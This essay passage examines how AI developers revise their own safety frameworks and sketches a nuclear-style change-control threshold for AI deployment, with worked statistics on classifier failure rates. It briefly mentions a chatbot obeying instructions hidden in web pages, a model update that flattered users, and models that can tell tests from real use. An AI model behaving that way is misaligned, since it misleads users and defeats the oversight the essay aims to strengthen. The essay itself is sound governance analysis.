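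There is no evidence that OpenAI dropped the tests to release that update, and tests of political persuasion might not have detected flattery. OpenAI's reason has some merit, because an influence campaign depends on how many people use a model and what they use it for, and those conditions are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. OpenAI repeats the argument in its 2026 governance framework. But monitoring can detect a manipulative model only after people have started talking to it, so the ability to monitor a model is not a reason to skip testing it beforehand.

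On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which applies to models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The standard already excluded threats from highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the change excluded threats from all sophisticated insiders. On May 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched under ASL-3.

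The company reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than theft. It also reasoned that few employees could steal a model, so they did not change the risk much. This is a plausible account of the most likely danger, but a single thief could pass a stolen model on to many others. A company about to be bound by a standard is also badly placed to decide that part of it is unnecessary.

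Anthropic's threshold for automated research is meant to detect when AI starts to dramatically accelerate its own development. One way to cross it is for the pace of progress to double, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold over a given period, so at double the pace it would grow 81-fold (9²) in the same period.

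On July 8, 2026, Anthropic revised this threshold for the second time since February. It specified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools were dramatically speeding up research but other factors kept overall progress constant or slowing. It argued that progress might then continue at the same rate instead of accelerating. This fits the threshold's purpose, but it also resolved an unclear case in a way that made the threshold harder to reach. The company's next risk report assessed its models as of July 15, a week later.

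METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports METR's estimate from Anthropic's private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as the baseline, against a threshold of 2. In the policy's example, that would mean growth by a factor of about 76 instead of 81. AI progress probably can't be measured precisely enough to tell these apart. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

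thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critical commentary, complained that the company conceded versions of several objections without changing its conclusions. METR had also been unconvinced by the previous report. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

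On November 9 Anthropic published an assessment of its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. The next day it stated in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the threshold can depend on the pace of research across many models. A review triggered only by releases could easily miss this kind of change.

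Four months after the July revision, Anthropic still concluded that it had met the threshold. This is evidence against the suspicion that the company revises its thresholds to avoid meeting them. Applying the old and new wording to the same figures would be a better check on any revision.

### Rules that a company can rewrite

Developers can change their frameworks much faster than a regulator can change a rule. Anthropic revised its framework four times in the four and a half months after rewriting it in February, while the NRC took about two years to turn its staff's 1997 proposals into a new rule. OpenAI extended its monitoring within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. The frameworks also cover training and internal use, which most of the laws on release do not cover.

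Unlike a nuclear licensee, an AI developer can rewrite the criteria that apply to it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk assessment is adequate, and they also propose changes to the policy. The board must approve those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, and Anthropic must publish them by the date they take effect. OpenAI's leadership can also propose changes to its governance framework. The company presents material changes to two boards for oversight, but it may publish them, with its reasons, up to 30 days after making them. It could therefore release a model under a revised rule before outsiders know about the change.

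Meeting a threshold also has limited consequences. When Anthropic's risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, the company's policy requires that an outside reviewer see the full version. The reviewer can publish criticism but cannot stop a release. The policy commits Anthropic to delay such a model only in certain circumstances, such as when the company is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

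On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements for four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to assess its models during training and internal use. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised in September that such evaluators would have "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who objected that the assessors could not read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the arrangement over time.

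Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports but may not suppress a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how the removals limit its conclusions. This makes it harder for OpenAI to misjudge a change without anyone noticing, but OpenAI still decides whether to go ahead with the change.

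## How would a nuclear-style threshold work for AI deployment?

AI developers now decide for themselves which changes need a new assessment, and the outside assessors they invite cannot make them wait. A threshold like the one in the nuclear rule 10 CFR 50.59 would specify in advance which changes need outside approval. Searches found no published proposal that adapts this rule to AI, so the threshold drafted here is an illustration with invented figures.

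Some recent proposals come close to a nuclear-style threshold. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on robots controlled by AI, points out that a claim that a system is safe to deploy can lapse "without an obvious failure". This can happen when someone fine-tunes the model, adds a tool, changes the network or lets new people use the system. The paper recommends targeted retesting after minor changes and re-evaluating the whole system after changes to, for example, its core behaviour. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests arguing that each new version is safe by comparing it with the previous one, using dated evidence that others can trace back to earlier versions. A nuclear-style rule would add a point at which the developer has to stop and ask for approval.

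### The parts and their counterparts

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is safe enough "to deploy in a given way". A safety case therefore covers only one kind of deployment, much as a nuclear safety analysis covers one plant, and a developer can compare a proposed change with the safety case. The other parts of the nuclear rule also have counterparts in AI deployment.

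| Nuclear rule | AI counterpart | Example for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Safety analysis | Safety case | The argument that the chatbot gives criminals little help |
| Design function | What a safeguard has to do | A classifier blocks harmful requests |
| Analysed bounds | Tested uses, tools and users | Text conversations with adults, without web access |
| Method of evaluation | Test suite and procedure | The harmful prompts, the settings and the model that scores the answers |
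| Limit on a barrier | Highest acceptable failure rate | At most 1.0 per cent of harmful requests succeed |

A change can affect a safeguard without altering it. If a company adds a translation feature, users may start sending requests in languages that the classifier handles badly. The nuclear rule covers such indirect effects, and an AI rule would have to cover them too. The method of evaluation has to include the scoring model, because two scoring models can produce different failure rates for the same answers.

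### A draft threshold

A developer would screen every change. It would write an evaluation of any change that affects a safeguard or the evidence for it, and of any use of the model outside the tested uses. It would need a reviewer's approval before a change or use that would:

1. increase a safeguard's failure rate by more than a tenth of the margin left at the last review (the developer's tests must rule this out);
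2. make possible a kind of harm that the safety case does not cover;
3. exceed or alter a limit in the safety case;
4. replace a method of evaluation with one that the reviewer has not approved for that purpose.

The reviewer could be a regulator or an independent body, as long as the developer cannot overrule it. As in nuclear regulation, the developer would apply the criteria only to changes it already believes are safe.

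The draft condenses the eight nuclear criteria but is stricter in two ways. It measures increases from the last review rather than the last change, so a developer cannot use up most of the margin in ten small steps without another review. It also requires the developer to show that the increase is small, whereas in 1999 the NRC stopped treating uncertainty alone as a reason for review. The threshold of one tenth of the margin comes from the NRC's rule on radiation doses. It has no basis specific to AI, so a regulator could choose a different share.

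### Four changes

Suppose a company's safety case covers text conversations with a chatbot that cannot use the web. The company rewrites part of the system prompt to make the answers shorter and blunter. A spelling correction would pass the screening, but instructions about tone can affect safety, as Grok's antisemitic posts showed. The company therefore writes an evaluation and retests the model's refusals with the new prompt. It does not need to retest the misuse classifier, which reads users' requests separately. If the tests show that refusals have hardly changed, the company can release the new prompt and report it later.

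Next, the company replaces the misuse classifier. This changes a safeguard directly, so the company must write an evaluation. Whether the change also needs approval depends on how often each classifier fails and how precisely the company has measured those failure rates.

The company then gives the chatbot access to the internet and lets it fill in forms and send messages. The weights are the same and the old test results are still correct, but those tests covered a chatbot that could only talk to its user. Now the chatbot could obey instructions hidden in a web page or send a user's private documents to a stranger. According to the NRC's 2019 guide, a new type of accident needs a different analysis, "not simply a revision of an existing analysis". Likewise, the company cannot use the chatbot's refusal rate on harmful requests to estimate how often it will leak documents.

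The company therefore needs approval under criterion 2. The nuclear rule would let it disregard an extremely unlikely leak, but without any record of similar use, it has little basis for judging a leak that unlikely. The company might avoid having to apply by giving the chatbot a stored copy of an encyclopaedia to look things up in without sending anything.

Finally, the company trains a new model and evaluates it with a new test suite, because its models have become too good for the old suite to measure the differences between them. Criterion 4 requires approval of the new suite before the company relies on it. The model may need approval under the other criteria, but the company cannot apply Criterion 1 until it has a valid test.

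### The classifier in numbers

Under the safety case, at most 1.0 per cent of harmful requests may succeed. In a test, the old classifier let through 0.40 per cent of harmful prompts and the new one 0.45 per cent. The old classifier's margin was 1.0 − 0.40 = 0.60 percentage points, and the allowance is a tenth of that, or 0.06 points. The measured rise is 0.05 points, so the new classifier seems to be within the allowance.

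However, the company tested each classifier on 10,000 independent prompts, so it is comparing 40 failures with 45. The standard error shows how much such a difference typically varies by chance:

√[(0.0040 × 0.9960 + 0.0045 × 0.9955) / 10,000] ≈ 0.0009, or about 0.09 points

This is larger than the difference. The company calculates a one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the rise by adding 1.645 standard errors to the measured difference, which gives about 0.20 points. The new classifier may be better than the old one, or the failure rate may have risen by more than three times the allowance.

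Even an exact copy of the old classifier would fail a test of this size if each let through 40 prompts, because the upper bound on the rise would still be about 0.15 points. To pass, the new classifier would have to let through no more than 32, a fifth fewer than the old one. The table shows how many prompts the company would need to bring the upper bound below 0.06 points if the old classifier's measured rate stayed at 0.40 per cent.

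| New classifier's measured rate | Measured rise (points) | Prompts needed per classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40% | 0 | 60,000 |
| 0.43% | 0.03 | 250,000 |
| 0.45% | 0.05 | 2.3 million |

The last figure assumes that the measured difference stays at 0.05. If the true difference is 0.05, the measured difference will exceed 0.05 about half the time, and the company will then fail the test. The company would need about 5.2 million prompts per classifier for an 80 per cent chance of passing.

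The company could test fewer prompts by sending the same ones to both classifiers, because only the prompts on which they disagree would add to the uncertainty. If the new classifier missed everything the old one missed and a little more, about 135,000 prompts would be enough. If the two failed on unrelated prompts, pairing would barely reduce the number needed. Classifiers of different designs would probably fall somewhere in between. The company could also run the new classifier on real requests while the old one continued to do the blocking. Like sensors fixed to the outside of a pump, this would collect data without affecting the system's operation, and staff would have to judge only the requests on which the classifiers disagreed.

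With the original 10,000 prompts, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The NRC counts an increase in likelihood only if engineers can discern it, and nobody can tell five extra failures from chance, so the company could go ahead. But this would give companies a reason to run weaker tests. For the rise to be discernible at the same level of confidence, the measured failure rate would have to reach about 0.56 per cent with 10,000 prompts per classifier, and about 1.0 per cent, which is the limit, with 1,000.

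But putting the whole burden on the company may be too demanding for a change this small. The same test of 10,000 prompts shows with 95 per cent confidence that the new classifier's failure rate is below 0.6 per cent, well under the limit. A safety case could claim 0.6 per cent from the start instead of the measured 0.40, and a later change would count as an increase only if tests no longer supported that claim. The new classifier would pass, but so would one with a measured rate of 0.48 per cent, so some real declines in safety would go unreviewed. Developers would also have a reason to claim high failure rates, much as nuclear licensees have a reason to leave calculated doses high.

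These calculations apply only to requests like those in the test. If someone finds a new way to disguise a request, the true failure rate for requests disguised that way could be close to 100 per cent.

### A new model and a new test suite

A nuclear licensee can justify changing an element of its method by comparing the old and new results, but it cannot justify switching to another method this way. The industry's guidance had not clearly distinguished the two, and the NRC clarified the difference in 2019.

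For AI, removing 50 duplicate prompts from a test suite of 10,000 would change one element of the evaluation method. The company could run both versions of the suite on the same model and compare the results. Replacing the prompts with simulated office tasks would be a switch to a different method, which would need review regardless of the score.

Suppose the old model failed on 0.40 per cent of the old suite and the new model fails on 0.30 per cent of the new suite. The new model may still be worse. If the old model would have failed on 0.15 per cent of the new suite, the new model fails twice as often on the same tests. In 1997, the NRC's staff required licensees to use the same valid method to assess the situation before and after a change. The company should therefore run the new suite on both models, and the old suite too if it still gives useful results.

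A change of test suite would still need review even if the model scored worse on the new one. Nuclear licensees may adopt a more pessimistic calculation without prior approval. This works because the calculation will probably still be pessimistic when applied to the next change. A test suite that is hard for today's model may be easy for the next one, which may have trained on similar questions or may be able to distinguish tests from real use. A reviewer would need to examine what kinds of failure the suite can detect, which cannot be determined from one model's score.

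Such a rule could lead developers to keep bad tests to avoid applying for approval, and the NRC now makes the same complaint about its own rule. The rule could avoid part of this problem by letting a company run any new test alongside the old ones without approval, while requiring it to act on any danger the new test revealed. The company would need approval only to drop an old test that supports the safety case or to rely on a new one to clear a model. Running an outdated test for a few more months usually costs little.

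The reviewer could also approve the company's process for developing tests, as the NRC proposes to do for reactor models. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards describes this as a route for low- or medium-risk models. A similar restriction would make sense for AI. A company can check its tests of a misuse classifier against many real attempts at misuse, so a reviewer could find out whether the process produces good tests. Nobody has a comparable record of real cases for checking a test of whether a model could help someone start a pandemic, so the reviewer would have to examine that test directly.

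### AI in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants are the nearest existing case, because their regulators already have to fit AI into a system of change control, as they earlier had to do with ordinary software. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute produced a supplement on applying 10 CFR 50.59 to digital modifications and submitted it to the NRC for endorsement.

The text of 10 CFR 50.59 makes no exception for AI. A licensee that wanted AI to control a cooling pump would have to consider whether it could fail with a result that the safety analysis does not cover. It would probably have to consider this again whenever it retrained the AI.

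*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025), an NRC presentation, lists eight kinds of possible gap in the agency's regulatory framework, including initial testing programmes that may omit AI. An earlier review identified 71 regulatory guides with potential gaps. The working group still ranked new rulemaking among its least preferred options, because of the uses known so far and the maturity of the technology, and preferred several forms of guidance.

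British regulators studied two proposed uses of AI in a seven-month project, described in ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026). In both, AI would interpret images. It would learn from labelled examples beforehand, so it would not keep changing in use. ONR took no formal position. It saw no fundamental reason why the concepts would conflict with existing regulation, but stressed that their safety would depend on the detailed design. It also noted that nuclear sites so far have few AI systems in operation, particularly in support of safety functions.

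Researchers commissioned by ONR were more cautious. They reported that nobody had yet found a suitable way to assure safety and security where a failure of AI would have significant consequences. But they thought nuclear sites could use AI in a wide range of applications if the sites combined it with other technology.

ONR (2024), written with the American and Canadian nuclear regulators, explains how such a combination could work. Engineers set limits on the AI's inputs and outputs, and conventional systems enforce them. If every output within the limits is safe, the plant can rely on the system as a whole without trusting the AI. For example, an AI might recommend pump speeds to a simple controller that ignores any outside a safe range.

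The three regulators also discuss reusing AI in a new setting. An operator might take software that detects fires in an auxiliary building and use it in a room with safety equipment. The software is the same, but the operator has to consider the new conditions and the limits of the software's training. The chatbot with new internet access is a similar case.

The same paper describes how an AI system can get worse as the conditions around it drift away from its training data. Nobody has proposed a change, so a threshold for changes would not apply at first. The NRC staff's approach to worn parts could solve this by treating an avoidable delay in fixing the problem as a change.

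### Bounds on behaviour and bounds on access

A general-purpose chatbot is harder to confine than a system that reads images of welds. Engineers who have tested a vessel at two pressures can usually predict how it will behave at a pressure in between, because they know the physics. A model that behaves well in two conversations may behave badly in a third that seems to lie between them, and training on insecure code can make it hostile on unrelated subjects. A developer therefore cannot assume that a use is safe because it seems to fall between tested uses.

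The company can still limit what the model can do. Ordinary software can stop an agent from spending more than £100, contacting a website that is not on a list or deleting files, however badly the model behaves. Such limits would serve well as analysed bounds, because an outsider can check them and the company knows when it is about to loosen one. They are much less useful when the words themselves are harmful, as with instructions for making a poison. No simple controller can distinguish dangerous instructions from harmless chemistry, so the company has to rely on statistics like those for the classifier. For this kind of harm, the objection that behaviour has no bounds comparable to those on pressure is largely correct.

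Bounds could also apply to the company. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules about a model's properties should belong to a wider regime covering all the risks from a developer's activities, including how it handles algorithmic secrets and whether it watches for insiders who might sabotage safety systems. A safety case could specify who may edit the system prompt and how many people must check each edit. If the company later required fewer people to check edits, it would have to evaluate that change, even though the model was the same.

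In its *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation*, the NRC accepts an alternative to the nuclear criteria for plants that use certain newer methods of safety analysis. An AI regulator could likewise keep the idea of a threshold and write criteria that suit the evidence it has.

### Without an approved baseline

The four examples assume that a reviewer has accepted the company's safety case, but few AI developers have an accepted safety case. Without one, a threshold can only show that a new version is about as dangerous as the last one, which may already have been too dangerous.

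The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that President Trump's voluntary framework for frontier models amounts to de facto licensing. Even if it does, a developer still needs a written account of what the government found acceptable, because informal permission gives the developer nothing to compare later changes against. The government reportedly gave no such account when it restored access to Anthropic's Fable 5.

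A company could start by writing a safety case for a single product. A reviewer would examine it in full, and the accepted version would become the baseline. Anthropic's risk reports and the model reports under the EU's Code of Practice could serve as first drafts. The company would have to keep the safety case complete, since the rule might not cover changes to anything the safety case left out.

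Until a reviewer accepts a baseline, the threshold would be less useful, but a company could still apply it to its own safety case and record every change that would have needed approval. An investigator could later use the record to see when the company had departed from its own claims, though it would not show that the product was safe.

### Twenty changes a day

The three nuclear regulators called the pace of AI development "somewhat antithetical" to their industry's slow, methodical way of making changes, MeriTalk reported. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which discusses AI in government agencies, concludes that requiring full process for every minor adjustment would freeze deployment. It proposes a duty to act only on "material" changes, meaning those that significantly alter the outcomes, the reasoning or the people affected. For these changes, the agency would have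 to update a dossier on the system, give notice and explain the expected effect. If a change to the system effectively changed the rule the agency applies to the public, the agency would also have to follow the procedure for amending a rule.

Nuclear licensees handle frequent changes by screening them. If a developer made 20 changes a day, or 7,300 a year, and the proportions that NRC staff estimated for reactors applied, it would write about 77 evaluations a year and apply for approval once or twice. A developer would probably have to write more evaluations and apply more often, because many changes at a plant replace a part with an equivalent one, whereas developers often train a model further to make it behave differently.

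Software could do much of the screening. Nuclearn, a company that develops AI for the nuclear industry, has asked whether reviews under 10 CFR 50.59 could be entirely automated. AI developers could run a standard set of tests on every change and send only the unclear results to people. They should not rely on a model alone to judge whether its own update matters, and someone would still have to recheck a sample of the changes the software screened out.

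A reviewer could also authorise routine updates in advance, as the FDA does with its predetermined change control plans. According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), such plans can cover changes to a model's architecture. An AI company's plan might let it retrain its misuse classifier every week on newly discovered attacks. Each version would have to pass fixed tests, and the total increase since the last review would have to stay within the allowance. Retraining the main model would suit such a plan poorly, because nobody can yet list its possible effects well enough to write the tests.

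For larger changes, the reviewer could approve one stage at a time. ONR suggests that operators may need extra protective measures while they commission and first operate an AI system, until they understand the risks better. The company might first let a few hundred informed testers use the chatbot on the web, with a list of permitted sites and a person who confirms every outgoing message. It could then loosen one restriction at a time as results came in. Even the first stage would go beyond the tested uses, so it would be an experiment in the nuclear sense. The company should therefore need approval before that stage as well as before the full release.

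Some changes that fall below the threshold for outside review will still matter to users. Ferrario and Hatherley find the EU AI Act too coarse to deal with such changes, and a review threshold would have the same weakness. A company would therefore also need a lower threshold for deciding when to tell its users.

### Fixes that cannot wait

If a company discovered a new trick that defeats its misuse classifier but had to wait three weeks for approval of a repair, people could keep using the trick until then. In an emergency, American nuclear regulation (10 CFR 50.54(x)) lets a licensee depart from its licence conditions if it must act immediately to protect the public and sees no adequate way to do so while complying with them.

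An AI rule could let a company make a system more restrictive at once, as long as it sends its evaluation to the reviewer within a few days. The company might switch off a tool, block a type of request, limit who has access or restore a version the reviewer has already accepted. Such a rule would have covered OpenAI's return to the previous GPT-4o after an update that made the model flatter users.

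Hurried retraining should not automatically qualify for the emergency exception, since it can hide a problem from the usual tests without removing it. Restrictions can also do harm. If a classifier blocks every question about poisons, a parent whose child has swallowed one may not get help. Emergency changes should therefore expire after a short period, perhaps 14 days, unless the reviewer extends them. The company should also publish how often it uses the exception. If it used the exception every month, the reviewer would have to find out whether the threshold was too strict or the safeguards too weak.
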